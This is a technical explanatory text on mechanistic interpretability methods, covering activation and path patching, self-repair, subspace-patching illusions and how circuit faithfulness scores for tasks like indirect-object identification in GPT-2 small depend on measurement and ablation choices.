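In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of measure changes conclusions about real models. They started from Meng and colleagues' (2022) proposal that models like GPT-2 XL retrieve facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in"). Meng and colleagues had measured the effect of their interventions by the probability of the right answer.

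Zhang and Nanda changed the subject of each prompt, producing prompts such as "The Colosseum is in", and ran GPT-2 XL on them while inserting MLP outputs from the original prompt, five adjacent layers at a time. They did this at every token position and added up the effects across layers. The total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

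They repeated the experiment with random noise added to the subject's encoding instead of a replacement subject. The ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the choice of measure reversed which position seemed to matter more. The uneven slope of probability may explain much of this gap, since it can shrink many small effects and magnify a few large ones. These experiments show that a map of important positions depends partly on the measure used, but they don't show which position is more important.

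On IOI, probability and logit difference disagreed mainly about heads that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head's output could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, barely more than the 0.027 decrease they had set as the threshold for notable. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, so the probability measure missed that head. The logit difference has no lower bound, and it detected both. The two measures detected the same number of name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads.

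### The margin and the top answer

More recent work on larger models shows that models with similar logit differences can differ widely in how often they rank the right name first. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests IOI on three open models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B had almost the same mean logit difference, 4.00 and 3.95, and both gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. But the right name was Pythia's top prediction on 90.4% of prompts and OLMoE's on only 58.6%. On the remaining prompts, OLMoE mostly ranked function words or punctuation above both names.

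Xu reports a baseline in which GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues both found about 99%, and Xu does not explain the difference. A formatting problem specific to GPT-2 could be responsible, in which case the results for the larger models might be unaffected.

Xu then ablated five heads in OLMoE that attend strongly to the subject's name, as S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. The mean logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, equivalent to the odds falling from about 52 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The share of prompts on which the right name came first changed by less than a percentage point. Ablating five heads that resemble name movers cut that share by 18 percentage points.

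Xu concludes that in OLMoE one component determines which word ranks first and another determines the margin between the two names. A simpler explanation may be that the two scores compare the right name with different words. When the right name doesn't rank first in OLMoE, the top word usually isn't a name. The gap between Mary's logit and John's can therefore shrink a lot without changing how often Mary ranks first, as long as John's stays lower.

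That reading fits Xu's other example less well. In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and is right if it gives a two-digit number above 32. The score is the average logit of the numbers that are high enough minus the average logit of those that are too low. Ablating five heads in OLMo 1B, the third model, cut this difference by 1.98 from about 5, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, from 99.6%. The difference was probably large enough to begin with that the model could lose some of it and still answer correctly.

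Xu argues from these results that top-answer accuracy is the wrong main measure for ablation studies. That seems right when the goal is to find components that contribute to an answer, because accuracy would have missed both sets of heads. But a smaller margin isn't enough evidence that a model can no longer do the task. Researchers who claim this need to report how often the model still gets the answer right.

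## Activation patching and what a single swap shows

The logit difference measures how strongly a model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it doesn't identify the components behind the preference. To find them, researchers change one activation at a time and measure the difference again. The usual method is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
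2. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but replace one component's output with its saved output from the other prompt.

In the third run, the replacement affects only what the model computes after it. Researchers usually repeat the swap for each component they are studying and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

### The normalised effect

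Let $D$ be Mary's logit minus John's, including on prompts where John is the right answer. When the third run uses the original prompt, the normalised effect of the swap is

$$E = \frac{D_{\text{orig}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{orig}} - D_{\text{cf}}}$$

where $D_{\text{cf}}$ is the difference on the counterfactual prompt. An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to its counterfactual value.

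Wang and colleagues provide a numerical case. They ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts while replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. These heads tell the name movers which name to avoid, and the alterations changed either the repeated name, its place in the opening clause, or both:

| Prompt that supplied the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its place | Mean logit difference |
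|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (no change) | John | second | 3.55 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

In the last row, John is the right answer to the counterfactual prompt, so by symmetry $D_{\text{cf}}$ should be about −3.55. The normalised effect is then (3.55 + 3.16) / (3.55 + 3.55), or about 0.95, which means that swapping four heads almost fully reversed the model's preference.

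The two middle rows show that the heads carry both the name and its place, and that the place matters more. Wang and colleagues also swapped the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, which feed into the S-inhibition heads. Changing the place of the repeated name in these outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as the same swap in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect, so patching from a counterfactual prompt that swaps the names throughout would have missed these heads almost entirely.

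The formula does not work for the third row, because Mary is the right answer to both prompts and the denominator is close to zero. For pairs like this, researchers can divide the change by $D_{\text{orig}}$ alone. An effect of 100% then means the two names are tied, and a complete reversal is 200%.

### Components, connections and paths

Swapping a head's output changes both what the head adds to the logits and what every later component receives from it. To separate these effects, an experimenter can patch a single connection, which changes only what one chosen component receives from the head.

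To test the connection from, for example, an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query, Wang and colleagues first run the original and counterfactual prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the original prompt with the S-inhibition head's counterfactual output, holding every other head at its original output. This gives the query that the name mover would compute if only the S-inhibition head had changed. In a final run on the original prompt, they insert that query and recompute everything after it.

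Wang and colleagues call this path patching, although the change can spread from the name mover by any route. Patching only one complete path, such as S-inhibition head to name mover to logits, would also require holding fixed the later heads that use the name mover's output. The two methods are the same when the receiving end is the final residual stream, because no components come after it.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to trace its circuit backwards from the logits. It first tested the connection from each head to the logits, and swapping any of the three name movers sharply lowered the logit difference. It then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. The MLPs recompute during these runs, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes effects that pass through the MLPs between them. Direct logit attribution leaves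 out the MLPs' response.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that can give the same results when heads A and B are patched as whole components. In the first, A affects the answer only through B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, while B takes A's output and amplifies or partly cancels it. Patching the connection from A to the logits distinguishes the two, because it has an effect only in the second.

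### Restoring and destroying a signal

The third run can use either prompt. Inserting a counterfactual activation into the original run, also called resample ablation, destroys part of the signal for "Mary". Inserting an original activation into the counterfactual run restores part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, and stress that the two aren't symmetric.

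Take two components, A and B, that each carry a 1 on the original prompt and a 0 on the counterfactual prompt. A third component outputs either "A OR B", which is 1 if at least one input is 1, or "A AND B", which is 1 only if both are:

| Run | A, B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original with A destroyed | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual with A restored | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

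Under OR, destroying A doesn't change the output, because B still carries the signal, while restoring A brings the output back completely. Under AND, destroying A removes the output, while restoring A has no effect without B. An experimenter who only destroys components, or only restores them, can therefore wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters when the output depends on both. If A and B simply added half the signal each, destroying A and restoring A would each have an effect of one half, so a difference between the two effects suggests that the components interact.

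If patching in the original activation restores the preference in the counterfactual run, that activation was sufficient to restore it there. If destroying the activation removes the preference in the original run, its original value was necessary in that run. Both conclusions are relative to the prompts and interventions in the experiment, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of methods for splitting activations into interpretable features.

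Restoring one component can also recover the answer without locating most of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. If the counterfactual prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved output already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing, even though the model loses the answer if either component is destroyed.

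### Backup heads and negative heads

Real heads can behave somewhat like the OR case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on it. Other heads' contributions changed, which made up for most of the loss.

Wang and colleagues chose eight of these as the backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight attend and copy in much the same way as the regular name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend mainly to "John". So the label "backup" describes how their contributions change after the ablation better than it describes a shared function.

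Destroying the signal from the two negative name movers raises the lead of "Mary", so an experimenter who looked only for swaps that hurt performance would miss these heads, despite their large effect on the answer. They also help explain why removing the name movers caused only a small loss. With the name movers gone, both negative heads lowered the logit difference less, and one began to raise it.

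### Self-repair in other models

Later work found similar compensation outside IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they knocked out one attention layer in models recalling facts, another increased its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared two quantities after ablating a head, the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution to that logit:

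$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement contributes nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

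Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other heads. Removing a head often shrinks the normalisation's divisor, which scales up the remaining contributions. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 14.5, and a divisor 2% smaller raises that to about 14.8, which repairs 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

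They also found neurons in later MLPs that partly cancel a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The neuron never contributed to the answer, so it hasn't replaced the head. The negative name movers' response to the loss of the name movers also fits this pattern. A small ablation effect is therefore not good evidence that the model has a spare copy of the mechanism.

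Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that several heads may be able to perform the same task. In their account, the earliest head performs it and leaves a signal that stops later heads from performing it too, unless an experimenter removes the earliest head. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers also move names in more general text. When they gave backup heads the residual stream that the regular name movers normally receive, the backup heads also began to move names. But other heads don't seem to compensate when previous-token and induction heads are removed, so the explanation may apply only to some kinds of head.

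Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about self-repair when it comes to finding circuits. They argue that researchers mainly need to know whether a component matters, and that a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. That seems reasonable for typical heads in their data, but less so for IOI, where an experimenter whose only test was to remove the name movers together would have seen a loss of 5%.

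### Patching a direction

Self-repair can make an important component look irrelevant. The opposite error is also possible when researchers patch only part of a component's activation. An activation is a long list of numbers, and a model may represent a feature, such as which name came first, by a direction in that space instead of by any single number. To test a direction, researchers replace the activation's position along it and leave the rest alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, inserting the original signal into the counterfactual run gives

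$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{cf}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{orig}} - v\cdot h_{\text{cf}})\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change a model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. For example, suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers, and its effect on the output equals the second number. The activation is (2, 0) on the original prompt and (0, 0) on the counterfactual prompt. The first number differs between the prompts but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second number would change the output if it varied, but it is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant.

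Now patch along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together. A point's position along the diagonal depends on the sum of its two numbers, and its position across the diagonal depends on their difference. The patch takes the sum from the original activation, which is 2, and keeps the difference from the counterfactual one, which is 0. The result is (1, 1):

| What the patch replaces | Activation after the patch | Effect on output |
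|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The position along the diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal changes the output even though patching the whole component does not, because the diagonal patch turns variation that later layers ignore into variation they respond to. Lamsiyah and colleagues add a third number that carries the real signal. It is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and it also adds to the output. The diagonal patch then reproduces the original output exactly while leaving the real signal at its counterfactual value.

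### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small's ninth MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. A fixed matrix converts the 3,072 numbers in its inner activation into the 768 that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the inner activation's dimensions must be disconnected.

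The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause, so Mary was the right answer to both. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. Here the aim was to make the model treat the names as if they had traded places, and so prefer "John". They then split the direction into a disconnected part and the remainder, and patched each separately. They ran the same tests on a direction in the residual stream after that layer, where the S-inhibition heads' signal should be present. The table gives effects as a share of the original logit difference:

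| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Prompts on which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The remainder | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its remainder | 127.5% | 63.1% |

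Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, even though that part had no effect by itself, as expected from the two-number example. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, so the search there seems to have found a signal that the model normally uses.

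Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. A search that optimises only the effect on the output does not exclude them.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and that a patch combining such variation with an active direction reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

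Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects genuine signals. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, but when they remove the disconnected part of that direction, they find that patching the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

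This result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1, and under that definition the remainder, which points along (0, 2, 1), keeps the full effect. The genuine direction therefore passes. But the misleading direction in the same network, (1, 1, 0), has a remainder along the same line, so it passes too. The example doesn't show that the test rejects genuine signals, but it does show that the test can fail to separate them from misleading ones. (This is a special case, because the toy network has only one output. In GPT-2 small, the remainders can differ.)

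Wu and colleagues' simpler objection to the IOI result is that a direction that changes 4% of answers hasn't captured the signal at all. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this relative size still matters in GPT-2 small, because three such components could together reverse the answer. The model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so losing nearly half of the logit difference is a much larger change than in Wu and colleagues' example.

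Despite their disagreement, both groups conclude that the MLP plays little part in carrying the names' positions. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, changing about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the original paper, which has the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Part of the remaining dispute is whether the roles in the toy example are real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They argue that the same rotation in GPT-2 small would mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Their argument is persuasive for identifying which component normally carries a signal, but it matters less to someone who only wants a direction that can steer the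 output.

### Which claim a patching effect supports

If swapping a whole component's output changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", the result supports the second of the five claims, that the component affects the preference. This support is limited to the prompts and measure used in the experiment. A swap with no effect doesn't refute the claim, because the component may be part of an OR or AND arrangement, or later components may have compensated for the change.

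For a trained direction, even the second claim needs more support. Patching the direction affects the preference, but the model may not use that direction without the intervention. Checks such as removing the disconnected part can help show whether it does.

To test the third claim, that a sub-network suffices, researchers have to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. A successful restoration doesn't establish this claim, because the rest of the model is still running, including the later components that turn the restored signal into an answer.

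Several well-chosen swaps can help support the fourth claim, about the algorithm. The S-inhibition experiments, for example, show that the heads carry both a name and its position, which is more specific than showing that the heads matter. The experiments don't show how the model computes either one.

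## Scoring a whole circuit by the preference it recovers

Researchers test whether a circuit is enough to produce the preference for "Mary" by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the preference remains. They usually report the result as a percentage, called the faithfulness score.

### Two versions of the score

Let $D_M$ be the full model's mean logit difference over a set of prompts, and $D_C$ the mean logit difference with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated. The simplest version of the score is

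$$F = \frac{D_C}{D_M}$$

At 100%, the circuit has the same average preference as the model. At 0%, the two names are tied on average, and a negative score means that the circuit's average preference is for the wrong name. A score above 100% means that the circuit's average preference for the right name is stronger than the model's, which is also a mismatch because the aim is to explain the model.

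A second version subtracts whatever preference remains when the circuit is empty, that is, when the experimenter ablates everything:

$$F_0 = \frac{D_C - D_\varnothing}{D_M - D_\varnothing}$$

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses this version with probabilities in place of logits. Every connection outside the circuit takes its value from a counterfactual prompt. If the circuit is empty, the whole model runs on counterfactual values, so $D_\varnothing$ is the model's score on that prompt.

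The two versions agree when $D_\varnothing$ is zero. It should be close to zero when the replacements come from prompts about three unrelated people, because those prompts contain no evidence for either name. But if the counterfactual prompt makes John the right answer, $D_\varnothing$ is about −3.56 in GPT-2 small. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.78 then scores 50% on the first version and 75% on the second, and a circuit that leaves the names tied scores 0% on the first and 50% on the second. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same formula and the same kind of counterfactual prompt.

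### The IOI circuit's 87%

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside their circuit, leaving the MLPs running. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference.

They did not consider a high score sufficient, because a circuit can score well while leaving out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, and either one can produce the answer alone. One of them would score 100% but be only half of the mechanism.

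To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a criterion called completeness. The circuit should go on matching the model when an experimenter removes the same components from both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$\left|\,D_{C\setminus K} - D_{M\setminus K}\,\right|$$

In the example with two parallel circuits, let $K$ be the one the researcher found. Removing $K$ leaves nothing in the researcher's circuit, but the model still has the other copy and gets the answer right.

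A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of head, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. They also ran a greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes, and they had no interpretation for these sets. So something relevant to the task is missing from the circuit, but the test doesn't identify it.

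Another criterion, minimality, checks for components that don't belong. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a clear difference:

$$\left|\,D_{C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})} - D_{C\setminus K}\,\right|$$

The set $K$ is needed because heads can stand in for each other, as the backup name movers do. Wang and colleagues used the head's own class as $K$ for most heads, but had to choose more carefully for some. Every component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The test is fairly lenient because the researcher may pick whichever $K$ makes a head look most important.

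Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its mean logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they proposed, so it scored slightly better on faithfulness. It did worse on completeness, because removing random subsets or whole classes of heads hurt it much more than the same removals hurt the model. Neither circuit passed the hardest test, a greedy search, which found similarly large gaps between circuit and model for both.

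### What an average can hide

A circuit can match the model on average without matching it on individual prompts. Here is a case with two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | −1 | −100% |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25% |

Dividing the circuit's mean by the model's mean gives 100%, although the circuit gets the second prompt wrong. Averaging the two percentages gives 25%. Averaging is not clearly better, because the result depends heavily on prompts where the model has almost no preference. If the model's difference on some prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%.

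Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's mean preference by the full model's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gives a substantially higher score. Those percentages also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well.

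Wu, Tonin and Cevher measured the distance from a perfect score, $|1 - F_0|$, on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and found extreme values even when they chose a separate circuit for each sentence. This suggests that the extreme values arise not only because a circuit chosen for an average prompt fits some prompts badly, which would be a more reassuring explanation. One sentence reached about 20, while most others from the same template had low values. On that sentence, the distance was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections, then rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

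The extreme values mostly came from sentences where the full model's effect was close to zero, so the score's denominator was tiny. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found the same pattern on IOI and on the greater-than task, and in a second model. They conclude that most of the variation between prompts is benign.

That seems right for scores in the thousands of percent, but it doesn't cover wrong answers. When the model only slightly prefers the right word, as on the second prompt in the table, a modest gap between the circuit and the model is enough to reverse the preference. The percentage doesn't separate these reversals from harmless gaps, but reporting how often the circuit and the model choose the same word would.

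The same study found a more worrying kind of variation, between templates. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared the circuits for 1,000 agreement sentences, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentences' templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. Researchers often average over several templates to find "the" circuit for a task, and in a case like this the result may be a mixture of two circuits. (Drawing a new sample of prompts from the same template also changes which connections a search selects. A better way of ranking connections reduced that problem, but did not help with the differences between templates.)

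### Six choices in an ablation

Even with fixed prompts and a fixed formula, researchers still have to decide how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

| Choice | Some of the options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | heads and MLPs, or single neurons | heads |
| What to ablate | components, connections or complete paths | components |
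| What to put in place of the original activation | zero, a mean, noise, or the value from another prompt | a mean |
| Where in the prompt to ablate | at every token, or according to the positions the circuit specifies | by specified position |
| Which way to change the run | destroy the signal in the original run, or restore it in the counterfactual run | destroy |
| Which part of the model to change | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

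They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Some of these choices changed the IOI circuit's score considerably. Wang and colleagues specified which heads pass information to which, but their test kept every connection among the circuit's heads, including those outside their hypothesis. When Miller and colleagues ablated those extra connections too, the median score rose to well over 100%. This test matches the hypothesis best, and in it the circuit's preference for the right name is much stronger than the model's.

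Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score, as did replacing means with activations from individual prompts, although the second drop was not statistically significant when connections were ablated.

Scores were also higher on prompts that name the subject first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than on prompts that name the indirect object first. They rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

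None of these results is the one true score, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a written program, so they know how it works. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads requires each character's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation, which replaces the head's input with its value from another prompt, leaves that information intact, while zero ablation deletes it. The connection that carries positions is therefore necessary only under zero ablation. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

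This had already distorted the results of one evaluation. An earlier study tested three automatic search methods on this model and a similar one. It defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the methods searched with resample ablation, and all three seemed to miss parts of the circuit. After Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resample ablation and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

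### Seven choices at once

A researcher looking for a new circuit makes several such choices together. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure how much the conclusion depends on them. The study crossed seven choices on IOI in GPT-2 small:

- the objective used in the search
- the type of ablation
- the kind of counterfactual prompt
- the measure used to evaluate the circuit
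- the threshold for accepting a circuit
- the prompt format
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement classified the circuit as mainly in early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed.

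Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in either one were in both.

These figures partly reflect differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the main layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matched sizes. The searches therefore find something real about where the task happens, but two defensible analyses would still contradict each other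 more than a quarter of the time.

The evaluation measure mattered most for the statements. Fixing it reduced disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice removed about three percentage points at most. This isn't very surprising, because the measures don't all test the same claim. Comprehensiveness, for example, normally tests how much damage removing the circuit does, while sufficiency tests how much the circuit preserves by itself. Nearly every combination that used comprehensiveness produced an acceptable circuit, compared with 22% of those that used sufficiency. As a result, more than half of the accepted circuits had passed a test closer to necessity than to sufficiency.

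About a third of the accepted circuits had only 10 connections. Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as circuits got larger, so the smallest circuits seem to have done little better than guessing between the two names. Few researchers would propose such a circuit as a full account of IOI, so the 73.2% probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. The study also covers only one task in one small model, and it measures how much the circuit and its description change, not how much a given circuit's score changes.

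### Standard scores and known circuits

One remedy is to agree on a procedure. MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores search methods with the baseline-subtracted formula, using activations from counterfactual prompts as replacements. Instead of choosing one circuit size, it tests a range of sizes, up to the whole model. If $F_0(k)$ is the score of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, MIB's two measures are

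$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F_0(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F_0(k)\right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio is higher when a method finds the components that most help the right answer. The circuit-model distance is best at zero. It penalises a circuit for exceeding the model's preference as much as for falling short, so a method scores worse if it leaves out components like the negative name movers. Suppose a method's circuits recover 150% of the model's preference at half of the circuit sizes and 50% at the other half. Its performance ratio is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but its distance is 0.5.

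This makes methods easier to compare and removes an arbitrary choice of size, but the problem in the two-prompt example remains. As long as each $F_0(k)$ comes from averages over prompts, a circuit whose preference is too strong on some prompts and wrong on others can still get a distance of zero.

Another approach is to test scores on models whose circuits researchers already know. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of small transformers built for this purpose, each with a specification of the components that carry out its task. These models are simpler than pretrained language models, but researchers can use them to check directly whether the true circuit scores better than a damaged version of it.

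Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran this check on ten InterpBench tasks. They replaced some connections in each true circuit with the same number of others, then scored the original and altered versions by KL divergence from the full model. They also ran each circuit on separate prompts and recorded how often it gave the same answer as the model. The true circuits agreed with the model at least 97% of the time.

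When the replacements came from other prompts, the score usually favoured the circuit that agreed more often with the model. In comparisons between a true circuit and an altered version, it favoured the worse one at most 9.3% of the time on any task. The score was far less reliable with zero ablation. On one task, it favoured the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, and those circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better ones.

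Even when a circuit is known, it can be unclear which connections belong to it. Geng and colleagues needed a set of connections, but InterpBench specifies components. One model's specification lists 30 connections, though keeping only those would have cut off outputs that the components normally send elsewhere. Reproducing the components' full behaviour took 587 connections.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

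Geng and colleagues give a general explanation for such failures, which they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs of the components that remain. For example, an S-inhibition head in an isolated circuit still computes in its usual way, but some of its input now comes from another prompt or an average. These replacements can affect two circuits differently, so a circuit that is less disrupted by them may score higher than one that better matches the model's behaviour.

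To see how often this affects real searches, Geng and colleagues ran four automatic methods on four tasks with previously published circuits, including IOI. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The researchers used resample ablation to compare pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. The table shows how often the circuit with the better score gave worse answers on new prompts. The logit-difference rates for individual methods were calculated from the study's counts.

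| Search method | Worse circuit favoured by KL divergence | Worse circuit favoured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 23.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 8.4% |
| All four | 18.0% | 16.4% |

Neither measure avoids the problem, but on InterpBench the logit difference did much worse than KL divergence. In comparisons between a true circuit and one found by a search, the logit difference gave the better score to the circuit with lower agreement 27.4% of the time, against 4.6% for KL divergence. One reason may be that Geng and colleagues counted a larger logit difference as better even when it exceeded the model's own. A faithfulness score that penalised such excess might have ranked the circuits differently.

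Most of the mistakes on the four published tasks were small. Under KL divergence, the median loss from choosing the worse circuit was 0.67 percentage points, and the loss was five points or more in only 36 of 959 mistakes. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 new prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs of circuits were nearly tied, and the order of some would probably reverse on different test prompts.

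These rates are also hard to use as evidence for context distortion. Geng and colleagues measured the circuits' answers under resample ablation too, so the distortion affects those answers as well as the score they are used to judge. Some disagreement would arise even without distortion, because KL divergence depends on every probability, not just on which answer the circuit chooses.

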